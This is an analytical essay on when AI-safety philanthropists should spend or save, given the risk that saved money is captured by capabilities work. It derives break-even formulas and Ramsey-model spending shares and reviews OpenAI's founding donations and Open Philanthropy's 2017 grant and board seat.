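# Capture by Capabilities Work and the Timing of AI-Safety Spending

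## What does it mean to save AI-safety money, and how could it be captured?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and each has to decide how fast to give. A funder with $100 million for AI safety could grant it all this year to research groups, policy institutes and training programs, or invest it for five years and then grant the total. At 7% a year, about what the US stock market has averaged over the past century, it would grow to $140 million.

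Five years is also long enough for something to go wrong with the money. The funder may lose interest or lose a lawsuit. Less obviously, the money may end up paying for more powerful AI, which is what worried the funder. Capture here means the redirection of safety money, or of what it paid for, into capabilities work (work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful), against the donor's purpose in giving it.

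### Waiting and hurrying

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time in order to give more later. The economist Philip Trammell developed the best-known case for it, which he explains at length in an interview published by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) as *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* At 7%, money doubles about every decade, so it grows roughly a thousandfold in a century. Trammell thinks the cost of doing good rises more slowly than that, because most people are impatient and pay high interest to have things sooner, which benefits a more patient donor. Later donors will also know more. Nobody two centuries ago could have given bed nets against malaria, because nobody had heard of germs, and today's donors are probably missing opportunities just as large. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*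 (2018), Trammell had already written that this learning consideration "should swamp all else" (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, the economist's term for impatience). He also expects some future moment to offer better opportunities than the present.

Trammell conceded in the interview that people who expect transformative AI soon face a "very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". In July 2026 Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* they argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and should spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and progress speeds up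 sharply. Organizations are hard to scale now because good people are hard to hire, and AI workers would remove that limit. They present this as early-stage research, and MacAskill worries that the argument fails if good philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that more AI thinking can't speed up. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

The case for urgency is that money saved for later may arrive too late to be useful. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organizations need time to hire and plan. Money today is therefore worth more to it than money in two years. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that credibility with policymakers takes years to earn, and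 that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. Expected donations from others are another reason to give early. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) imagines a charity that will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 does more by giving it all this year than by splitting it, because the charity is short of money now and won't be next year.

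Manifund, a platform for quick public grants, made the crowding point against MacAskill in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It argued that most future donors to AI safety already hold AI shares, so if one donor's billion grows tenfold, everybody else's does too, and the donor's share of the total doesn't grow. MacAskill had estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029; Manifund's figure was 30 to 50%. A commenter on the forum copy quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, as saying that by then either humanity has lost or it is winning and "funding will be abundant".

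Learning, Trammell's main reason for waiting, is also a reason to spend now. Manifund argues that donors learn by making grants and checking the results, which they can't do by leaving the money in an index fund. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon AI will arrive and whether money can still influence the outcome after that.

Funders sometimes save money without deciding to. According to a Coefficient Giving grantmaker's post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one unfilled job there usually means that millions of dollars "just sit in an account for another year". A funder can therefore hold a lot of unspent money even if it thinks spending is urgent.

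### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its chief executive wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its largest funding partner is eager to give faster, and that it is preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

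Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, is the best public list of the other funders. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Funder | Expected 2026 total | What the figure rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; the program also covers biological and cyber defense |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
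| Macroscopic | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, animal welfare among them |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | A plan; it had raised over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |

With Coefficient Giving and half a dozen smaller funders, the list adds up to about $1.85 billion. This is somewhat too high because some dollars are counted twice. More than half of the field's yearly budget depends largely on one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. They provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds, and Moskovitz also pays for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round.

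Unspent money far exceeds yearly spending. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would provide close to $40 billion annually for all causes. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but even a small part would exceed what the whole field now spends, and most of it would be held for years before anyone spent it.

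### Drift, expropriation and capture

Writers on patient philanthropy have long worried that waiting can fail in two ways. One is value drift, which the EA Forum's *Value drift* defines as change in the values of an individual or a community. For saved money, this means the holder comes to want something else done with it. The entry adds that drift can be desirable, because people sometimes get wiser. This is awkward for a patient donor, because learning is a main reason to wait. When a holder changes their mind, it can be hard to tell from outside whether they have learned something or drifted.

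The other is expropriation, the loss of the money to an outside party such as a government or a court. Trammell's historical example is the waqf, a perpetual charitable trust under Islamic law. By his recollection, such trusts came to own between a tenth and a quarter of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire and carried out their missions well enough for a long time, but most were eventually lost to expropriation or the First World War. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, puts the chance that governments would outlaw such funds, if they grew as large as simple extrapolation implies, at about 100%. Trammell replied there that his argument is "entirely compatible" with a significant risk of expropriation each year. He is unsure whether the risk grows with size, because a large fund can split up or hire better lawyers.

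Trammell is relaxed about both dangers because he treats them as a yearly discount. If a fund has a 1% chance each year of disappearing, a donor subtracts about one percentage point from the return, and a good investment is usually still worthwhile. This works as long as the worst outcome is that the money achieves nothing.

That assumption fails if the money is captured. Suppose a court seizes the $100 million and a government spends it on roads. AI safety has lost $100 million, and nothing worse has happened. If the $100 million instead pays for the computing power to train a more capable model, the safety work still goes undone, and on the donor's own view of the risks, the world is also more dangerous than if the money had simply been lost. It is hard to say how much more dangerous. Frontier companies, which build the most powerful models, raise so much money that $100 million is small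 by comparison, so an extra captured dollar may change little, though an early dollar that helps a new company get started could change a lot.

Drift, expropriation and capture can overlap, but they are different. A holder who loses interest in AI and gives everything to malaria prevention has drifted, but there is no capture, and the money still does good. A government that seized a safety endowment and put it into a national AI program would be both expropriating and capturing the money. Capabilities spending is neither expropriation nor capture if nobody ever promised the money to safety. For example, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds AI safety research alongside a larger program that Manifund describes as leaning toward accelerating AI, but no safety donor has lost anything as a result.

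### Where the money can turn

Capture can start with the donor who holds the money, who may take a job at an AI company, make friends there, or become persuaded that helping a careful company win is best for safety. No rule stops a living donor from spending the money accordingly, since it is still their own. Forethought names value drift over a long saving period as a risk of the strategy it recommends. It suggests that donors bind their future selves by irrevocably handing control to independent foundations whose constitutions limit what the foundations can do.

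A donor who gives up control of the money to guard against a personal change of heart takes on a different risk, because the legal vehicle that holds the money can also fail. A nonprofit can restructure so that a business ends up with its staff and assets. A foundation can also keep its legal form while its wealth consists of one company's shares and its trustees sit on that company's board. Neither requires anyone's values to change. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, is the example people cite. Whether giving up control is a good trade depends on who can remove the trustees and who can sue them.

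The last place capture can happen is at the recipient. The donor has already spent the money, so what gets captured is whatever it bought, such as trained people, research methods, or a reputation for independence. A grantee may pivot to building AI systems, or its staff may leave and found a company that does. Critics cite Anthropic, whose founders came out of OpenAI, and Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work and was founded by former researchers at the grant-funded institute Epoch AI. Fast grantmaking may increase this risk. Coefficient Giving now asks for active sign-off from only one person besides the grant's main investigator, and it approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. There are good reasons for that speed, but it leaves little time to consider what a grantee will want to do years later.

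Timing affects which of these dangers the money is exposed to and for how long. A funder who saves the $100 million for five years leaves it exposed to changes in the holder and the vehicle throughout. A funder who grants it this year ends both exposures but immediately takes on the risk of changes in the recipient. The saver faces that risk later, when the money is eventually granted, but may know better by then whom to trust. Saving and granting also overlap in practice. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI runs over three years, and any part of such a grant that arrives early is still savings, held by the grantee.

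### Who gets to call it capture

Some people who care a great deal about AI risk don't think the main examples count as capture. They reason that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does, and that the leading companies set the norms, influence governments and own the models that serious safety research requires. They conclude that it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders than to leave that position to others. Anthropic has long defended its own existence on roughly these grounds. If the argument is right, safety donations that end up at a cautious frontier company have gone where they do the most good. Opponents answer that each additional strong competitor makes the others move faster, which leaves everyone less time to solve the safety problems. Much of the disagreement is about how much an extra frontier company speeds up the rest, and nobody can observe what would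 have happened without one.

Tying the definition to the donor's purpose settles some cases. Somebody who gave money so that a cautious company could build frontier models got what they paid for, whatever one thinks of the result. Cases where the purpose was vague are harder. Trammell had this problem when he looked for a historical rate of value drift. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, is about 400 years old, and he could not tell whether its founders cared about Scots in particular or had just picked a pressing problem of their day. A grant agreement that reads "to reduce catastrophic risk from AI" is similarly unclear, because a research institute and a frontier company can both claim, in good faith, to be following it. An agreement that forbids spending on training frontier models would at least give a court something to enforce.

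## How does a risk of capture change the arithmetic of spending now or later?

A donor can use simple arithmetic to settle much of the question of how much capture risk is too much. The capture formulas below are original and unpublished, and are labeled "own derivation". The Ramsey model and the general results about saving and interest come from the works named beside them.

### One dollar, two dates

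Suppose a funder can spend a dollar today or in five years, and call the good it would do today 1. The growth factor, R, is the good the dollar would do if it were saved for five years and nobody captured it. R depends on the investment return and on how much good a dollar can do later. At a 7% annual return, the dollar grows to $1.40, and if each later dollar does about 7% less good than one today, R is 1.3. A funder who expects many new donors should pick a lower R, and one who expects AI workers to make grants go further should pick a higher one.

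Let H be the chance of capture over the whole wait. With probability 1 − H the money survives and does R units of good. With probability H it ends up in capabilities work, and the harm factor, k, measures the damage: k units for every unit of good the money would have done. If k is 0, the captured money is merely lost. If k is 1, a captured dollar does as much damage as a safety dollar does good. Saving beats spending today only if

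R × [(1 − H) − H × k] > 1

Solving for H gives the highest chance of capture at which saving still breaks even (own derivation):

break-even H = (1 − 1/R) / (1 + k)

With R = 1.3, the numerator is about 0.23. If captured money is merely lost, the funder can tolerate a 23% chance of capture over the five years, or 5.1% a year. If k = 1, the tolerable risk halves to 11.5%, or 2.4% a year, because the damage doubles the loss from capture.

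| R over five years | Break-even H, k = 0 | Break-even H, k = 1 | Break-even H, k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 9.1% (1.9% a year) | 4.5% (0.9% a year) | 2.3% (0.5% a year) |
| 1.3 | 23% (5.1% a year) | 11.5% (2.4% a year) | 5.8% (1.2% a year) |
| 2 | 50% (12.9% a year) | 25% (5.6% a year) | 12.5% (2.6% a year) |
| 10 | 90% (36.9% a year) | 45% (11.3% a year) | 22.5% (5.0% a year) |

The break-even chance of capture never rises above 1/(1 + k), however large R gets. If k = 1, that ceiling is 50%, because at that chance the expected harm from saved money cancels the expected good, no matter how much the money grows. Moving from R = 10 to R = 100, the two ends of Forethought's forecast for investments, raises the break-even chance only from 45% to 49.5%. Past about tenfold growth, then, who will control the money matters much more to a saver than how much further it grows.

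People who deny that the main cases are capture can use the same formula with a negative k. Somebody who thinks that a dollar reaching a cautious frontier company does half as much good as a safety dollar would set k at −0.5. With R = 1.3, the break-even chance is then 46%, or 11.6% a year. At k = −1, the money does as much good at the company as it would in safety work, so the risk doesn't affect the decision. Much of the argument about Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore about the sign of k, which data on how often money changes hands can't settle.

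The formula also overstates the value of spending today, because it counts a dollar spent now as worth 1 even though the grantee may turn to capabilities work too.

### Deciding again every year

Few funders commit to a single later date. Most look at the pot each year and decide whether to hold it for another. Suppose the good a pot can do is proportional to its size, W, and grows at a yearly rate r if the funder waits. Let h, the hazard, be the chance that somebody captures the money in a given year. Waiting a year gains r × W. It also carries a chance h of losing W and doing damage of k × W. The funder should keep waiting as long as (own derivation)

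r > h × (1 + k)

With a 7% return, a funder can accept a hazard of up to 7% if captured money is merely lost, 3.5% if k = 1 and 1.75% if k = 3. If later spending may also come too late to matter, we subtract a discount rate, δ, from r. This is the yearly rate at which delay makes spending less valuable for such reasons. The rule becomes r − δ > h × (1 + k).

This rule allows a slightly higher hazard than the two-date formula. An R of 1.3 over five years is equivalent to r = 5.4% a year, so the rule allows a hazard of 5.4% for k = 0 and 2.7% for k = 1, compared with 5.1% and 2.4% earlier. Part of the gap arises because the rule ignores the risk to the year's growth. For k = 1, the two-date formula also counts all damage at the pot's final size, although money captured in the second year comes from a smaller pot. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about h and k.

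The yearly rule can mislead badly when the return or the hazard is about to change. Suppose r is 5% this year, h is 4% and k is 1. Since h × (1 + k) is 8%, the rule favors spending. But if the funder expects the pot's value to double next year, with the same hazard, waiting through both years is worth about 1.8 for each dollar, counting the damage from capture, against 1 for spending today. MacAskill and Davidson expect roughly this pattern for AI, with a few ordinary years and then a jump. A funder who shares that forecast can reasonably wait through years when the rule favors spending. If the hazard only rises and the return only falls, the yearly rule is exactly right, and the funder should spend in the first year that r no longer exceeds h × (1 + k).

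If r exceeds h × (1 + k) every year, the funder waits forever and never does any good. This follows from assuming that the good done is proportional to the money spent, so that the hundredth million does as much good as the first. That is roughly true for a donor who supplies 1% of a field's budget, but not for one who supplies half, because the best projects get funded first and each further million goes to something worse.

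### The Ramsey model

The standard tool for spreading spending over time when returns diminish is a model that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Michael Dickens, in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), applies it to philanthropy. A funder holds capital that earns a fixed return and pays for one cause indefinitely. The funder adds up the good done at every moment, counting later good at a discount, and looks for the spending plan with the largest total. In the best plan, the share of the pot to spend each year is constant:

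share to spend each year = r − (r − δ)/η

Here r is the yearly return on the invested money. The discount rate δ accounts for the possibility that later spending never happens or does less good. Dickens lists extinction, expropriation, value drift and changing opportunities as reasons to discount, and rejects the idea that people matter less because they live later.

The last symbol, η (eta), measures how fast returns diminish. Each time yearly spending doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2 to the power η. After a doubling, an extra dollar is worth 62% as much if η is 0.7, half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. When η is high, the first few million dollars each year matter far more than the rest, so underfunding a year loses a lot of value.

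The formula subtracts the rate at which yearly grants should grow, (r − δ)/η, from the rate at which the pot earns, r. If r = 5%, δ = 2% and η = 1, grants should grow by 3% a year. The pot must also grow by 3% to keep up, so the funder can spend the remaining 2%. With η = 1, the share spent always equals δ, whatever the return. A low η can make the share negative. With η = 0.5 and the same r and δ, it is −1%, and the funder never spends, which is again the problem of waiting forever.

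Economists have estimated η mostly from how individuals treat their own consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of extinction risk and growth under transformative AI, uses values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range meant to cover the reasonable estimates. It also warns that extending a person's attitude to their own spending to humanity's attitude to existential risk is a leap. Extending it to grants for AI safety is at least as big a leap, so it is better for a safety funder to consider the whole range than to pick one value.

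Two of the model's conditions fit AI safety poorly. Dickens assumes one funder, or several who coordinate. He also assumes that δ is constant, and notes that the model breaks down if the spending itself reduces extinction risk, because δ then changes. Safety spending is meant to reduce that risk, which is one reason to build numerical models of it. The simple formula is still useful for seeing whether capture favors spending now or later, and why.

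### A single seizure or a slow leak

Capture can be sudden or gradual. A board might vote to convert a charity into a company, taking the whole endowment with it. Or a grants committee might grow friendlier with a frontier company each year, with a few percent of the fund going to projects that mostly help the company build better products. If the expected yearly loss is 3% of the pot in both cases, the same rule, r − δ > h × (1 + k), applies to both for a small donor whose good is proportional to the money. With diminishing returns, the two forms of capture can have opposite effects on when to spend.

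If capture takes the whole fund at once, with a chance h each year, it adds h to the discount rate, just as a risk of the world ending would. Spending continues as planned until the seizure and then stops, so each later year counts only if the fund survives until then. If capture instead drains a share h of the fund each year, it lowers the return by h, because spending continues but the fund grows more slowly. Dickens treats other risks the same way, putting partial losses into the return and complete losses into the discount rate.

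This example uses r = 5%, δ = 2% and h = 3%, and leaves out k for now. The shares are this report's own derivations from the Ramsey formula.

| η | No risk of capture | Everything taken at once | Slow leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 5% | 2% |

For a $100 million fund, the threat of a single seizure raises this year's grants to $5 million whether η is 0.7, 1 or 2. A leak raises them from $0.7 million to $2 million when η is 0.7, leaves them at $2 million when η is 1, and cuts them from $3.5 million to $2 million when η is 2.

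Each of the two right-hand columns shows a single figure only because the 3% hazard happens to equal the gap between r and δ. With a 1% hazard, a leak risk would raise the share from 0.7% to 1.1% for η = 0.7 and lower it from 3.5% to 3% for η = 2, while a seizure risk would raise it to 2.1% and 4%, respectively. These changes are in the same directions as with a 3% hazard.

Losing part of its savings to capture gives a funder one reason to spend more now and another to spend less. Each dollar saved buys less later, which favors spending now. But the funder is also poorer over the long run, so it will be short of money in later years. If returns diminish steeply, underfunding a later year does a lot of harm, and the funder cuts back today to protect it. Households that learn their pensions will pay out less than promised face a similar choice. Some would give up on saving and enjoy the money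 now, but many would save more. The funder should spend more now if η, which measures how steeply returns diminish, is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

When a seizure takes all the money at once, the second reason no longer applies. Cutting back today protects only the years before the seizure, because no money is left for the years after. The funder probably has fewer of those earlier years than planned.

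Economists know the leak result as a general fact about saving. Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2022), in *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, prove it for a wide class of problems, using a quantity that equals 1/η in the Ramsey model. In their simplest example, a person divides money between today and tomorrow. When the return falls from 50% to zero, their formula implies that the person cuts today's share from 55% to 50% if η = 2, raises it from 40% to 50% if η = 0.5, and keeps it at 50% if η = 1.

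They also show that later income changes the answer. A lower return raises spending today whenever the ratio of the saver's total resources (savings plus the present value of money still to come) to savings alone is greater than η. A funder with $100 million saved and new donations worth $100 million on the way has a ratio of 2, so a leak favors spending more now for any η below 2 (own application). Only money already in the fund leaks, so it makes sense to use that first and let the new money cover the later years. Many AI-safety funders expect large donations from AI-company staff, so their case for holding back in response to a leak is weaker than the table suggests. It gets stronger again if the new money will sit in an equally leaky fund.

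*The Response of Consumption to Interest Rates with Borrowing Constraints* (2026) finds a similar limit for people who can't borrow freely. When η is above 1, a lower return reduces their present spending only if their wealth is above some threshold. The effect applies to savers who live mainly off their savings.

Dickens suggests that large philanthropists spread money among several trusted holders, or among countries, so that no single failure takes all of it. The average loss stays about the same, but a small chance of losing everything becomes more like a small, steady loss. He thinks this is usually worthwhile. When the average losses are equal it must be, because with diminishing returns, keeping 97% of the budget for certain does more good than a 97% chance of keeping all of it and a 3% chance of keeping nothing (own derivation). The holders have to fail independently, though. Ten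 foundations that own the same company's shares, with trustees who know one another socially, could all change their minds in the same year.

### When captured money does harm

The table above treats captured money as merely lost. Now let k be positive, and assume that the damage done by a captured dollar stays k times the good that an extra safety dollar would do at the time. Under either form of capture, the best plan then has grants growing each year at

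(r − δ − h × (1 + k))/η

and the share of the pot to spend rises by h × k/η (own derivation). In plain terms, every dollar sitting in the fund now carries a running cost in possible damage, and the way to cut that cost is to hold fewer dollars.

With h = 3% and k = 1, the risk of a single seizure calls for spending 9.3% of the fund a year if η is 0.7, 8% if η is 1, and 6.5% if η is 2. For a leak, the figures are 6.3%, 5% and 3.5%. At η = 2, the leaky fund spends the same as it would with no risk of capture, because the reason to hold back and the reason to hurry cancel out.

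More generally, a leak favors spending less now only when η is greater than 1 + k. If captured money is merely lost (k = 0), any η above 1 is enough. If it does as much harm as safety money does good (k = 1), η has to be above 2, which is the top of the range in *The Economics of p(doom)*. So anyone who thinks capture is seriously harmful, but also sees a leak as a reason to wait, must think returns diminish very steeply.

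Assuming a constant k is convenient, but k may vary with the amount captured. Seizing the whole fund might provide enough money to found a new company, while taking a few percent a year would not. The damage would then rise faster than the amount taken, which favors spending sooner or splitting the fund.

### The problem of the empty pot

A serious objection to using the Ramsey model for all-at-once capture is that, when η is 1 or more, the model treats spending nothing as infinitely bad. With η = 1, cutting yearly grants from $1 million to $100,000 loses as much good as cutting them from $100,000 to $10,000, and every further tenfold cut loses the same amount again, without end. Any plan with some chance of an empty pot, however tiny, then has an expected value of minus infinity, so the model can't rank such plans against each other. Dickens accepts that this makes little sense, since real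 people tolerate a small chance of losing everything.

The usual way around this problem is to leave the years after the loss out of the sum, on the grounds that the funder can't change them. That is why h is added to δ above. The answers look sensible, but when η is 1 or more, this method ignores an infinite term. The leak column avoids the problem because a pot that shrinks by 3% a year never reaches zero.

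The model has the same flaw at the other extreme. A funder who grants everything this year has no money left next year, so with η of 1 or more, the model also ranks "give it all now" as infinitely bad. Because the model can't recommend that option, it is a poor way to judge an argument about whether to take it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids infinite losses by assuming that humanity's consumption never falls below a fixed floor. Other donors' money gives a safety funder a similar floor. If a court or a board takes one fund, other donors keep paying for research, so the field's budget falls but doesn't reach zero, and the loss is finite.

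Other donors' spending also affects how quickly a funder's own returns diminish. If the field as a whole has η = 2 and one funder supplies 5% of its spending, that funder's effective η is about 0.1 (own derivation), because doubling its grants hardly changes the total. Its returns are nearly proportional to its spending, so for it the yearly rule r − δ > h × (1 + k) is a better guide than the Ramsey formula. For Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half of the field's budget, the effective η would be above 1, and whether it faces a leak or a seizure matters a good deal. Dickens similarly argues that a funder with a small share of the money, among others who spend too fast or too slowly, should spend either all of its money or none of it.

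### Holders who change a little every year

The analysis above assumes that money is captured at a known rate. Value drift is different because the person whose values change also decides whether to keep waiting. A master's thesis in economics, summarized on the EA Forum, models this with a chain of decision makers who must together make one irreversible choice, such as a single very large grant. Each can decide now or pass the choice to the next. Later decision makers know more, but their values have moved further from the first one's.

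A small example shows how this goes wrong (own illustration, using the thesis's assumption that the loss grows with the square of the drift). Each year of waiting adds 4 points of learning and moves values one step, and a holder's loss is the square of the number of steps from their own values. Waiting two years would be best for the first holder, with a gain of 8 and a loss of 4, for a net gain of 4. But the decision has to come within five years, and nobody can bind a successor. The holder in year four would wait one more year, since that gains 4 and loses 1. The holders in years two and three would also wait. The holder in year one would break even by waiting until the end, and so has no reason to spend sooner. The first holder can see that passing the money on means a decision in year five, which gains 20 and loses 25, and so spends at once and gets nothing from learning.

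The decision therefore comes too early for everyone, which no yearly discount rate would have predicted. A 3% discount rate reduces value by the same proportion for each year of waiting. Here, waiting one year is better than spending now, and waiting two is better still, but because the wait could stretch to five years, the first holder does best to spend immediately.

A commenter under the summary, who works on the timing of giving, had been treating value drift as an addition to the discount rate, like any other yearly chance of losing the money. The commenter accepted that the thesis describes a different danger. A holder whose values are certain to shift a little each year may need to spend much faster than one whose values probably won't change but might change completely, because small shifts let each year's holder put off the decision again. Adding to the discount rate still seems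 right for sudden drift, but the thesis fits better for a donor who is slowly making friends at a frontier company. Its model assumes that losses grow with the square of the drift. If they were proportional to the drift, the model would give either full delegation or none.

In the example, the first holder would get the 4 points if something made the year-two holder decide, as a fixed closing date does. In *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, Jaag (2026) models when a foundation should have one. In his model, a later board that shares the founder's aims should stay free to choose, as long as a closing date wouldn't affect anyone else's effort. A board that enjoys its own control, jobs or prestige keeps the foundation running after it has stopped being useful, and a closing date can then work better than either a perpetual charter or a free choice. Jaag is concerned with boards that won't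 shut down, not boards captured by capabilities work, but a closing date also limits exposure to capture. With an illustrative hazard of 2% a year, the chance of capture is 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty.

A fixed closing date has drawbacks. The board can't move it after learning something important, and in Jaag's model managers put less effort into building up an institution that will close sooner. When that effort matters enough, a perpetual charter can be the best choice. Jaag also distinguishes how long a foundation lasts from how long its grants last. A fund that closes on time can still leave its last grantees with several years of money.

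## How often has safety money ended up in frontier development?

A donor who wants to use these formulas needs a figure for the hazard, and the obvious source is past cases, of which there are few. People who worry about capture nearly always cite OpenAI and Anthropic, and since April 2025 they have also cited Epoch AI and Mechanize. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a useful contrast because AI safety lost a lot of promised money for reasons unrelated to AI. In each case it matters what the donors gave the money for and whether they still held it when things changed.

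### OpenAI's founding donations

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine other people founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its stated aim was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely as possible. The backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but much less arrived. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk's total is $38 million in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and about $44 million in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims*.

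These donations paid for capabilities work from early on, since most of OpenAI's research aimed to advance the state of the art. Musk left the board in February 2018, after the other founders turned down his proposal to take control. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which let investors profit from the research. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Most of the staff moved to the new arm.

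OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that plan in May 2025, a few weeks after twelve former employees told a court that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the company's $500 billion valuation, and Microsoft received 27%. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the nonprofit stayed in control.

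Musk had sued by then, first in a California state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use money for the purpose the donor gave it for. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers expected the whole case to depend on whether they had. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), it also argued that the donations came without conditions. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. She refused in January 2026 and sent the charitable-trust claim to a jury.

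Musk's suit against OpenAI went through more than two years of litigation without a ruling on whether the founding donations bound OpenAI to anything. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the charitable-trust claim as untimely, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that a precedent for looting charities would damage charitable giving, according to the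 Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the nonprofit's minority stake to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's defenders can answer that the nonprofit has never been richer. By Manifund's estimate, the OpenAI Foundation will spend more than five times as much this year as Musk ever gave. Both descriptions seem fair, since the charity has far more money than its donors could have expected, but outsiders own most of what those donors paid to start.

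But OpenAI is a weaker example of capture than its reputation suggests. Musk's complaint was mainly about who profits, and he had founded a competing AI company, xAI, the year before he sued. Safety donors had no reason to expect OpenAI to stay out of capabilities work, because it never said it would. The better argument for capture is that they accepted frontier research on the understanding that no investor could press the nonprofit to hurry, and from 2019 investors could. On that reading, the donors lost the nonprofit's freedom to go slowly, which is a real loss but hard to measure in dollars.

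### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, supplied the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and took on oversight of its safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

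Open Philanthropy (2017) said in explaining its grant to OpenAI that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. It thought general support would probably do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership, which would give it a part in shaping OpenAI's approach to safety. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It planned to reassess the grant after three years by asking whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become one.

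In the same document, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The personal ties to people at OpenAI thus came before the grant.

Critics immediately objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money itself mattered little to OpenAI, and that the valuable part was a safety funder's endorsement.

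OpenAI received the 2017 grant as general support and did roughly the work that Open Philanthropy had said it was doing, so nobody redirected the money. The grant is better described as an attempt to gain influence, and the evidence on whether it worked is discouraging. Karnofsky sat on the board for a few years. In November 2023, after he had left, the board dismissed Altman, in part because of staff concerns about his handling of safety. Pressure from employees and investors led to Altman's reinstatement within five days. A nonprofit board seat gives less power than it appears to when staff and investors can overrule the board.

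Whether the grant also sped up AI progress is a separate dispute that bears directly on the harm factor, k. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant delayed the for-profit shift that critics blame on it.

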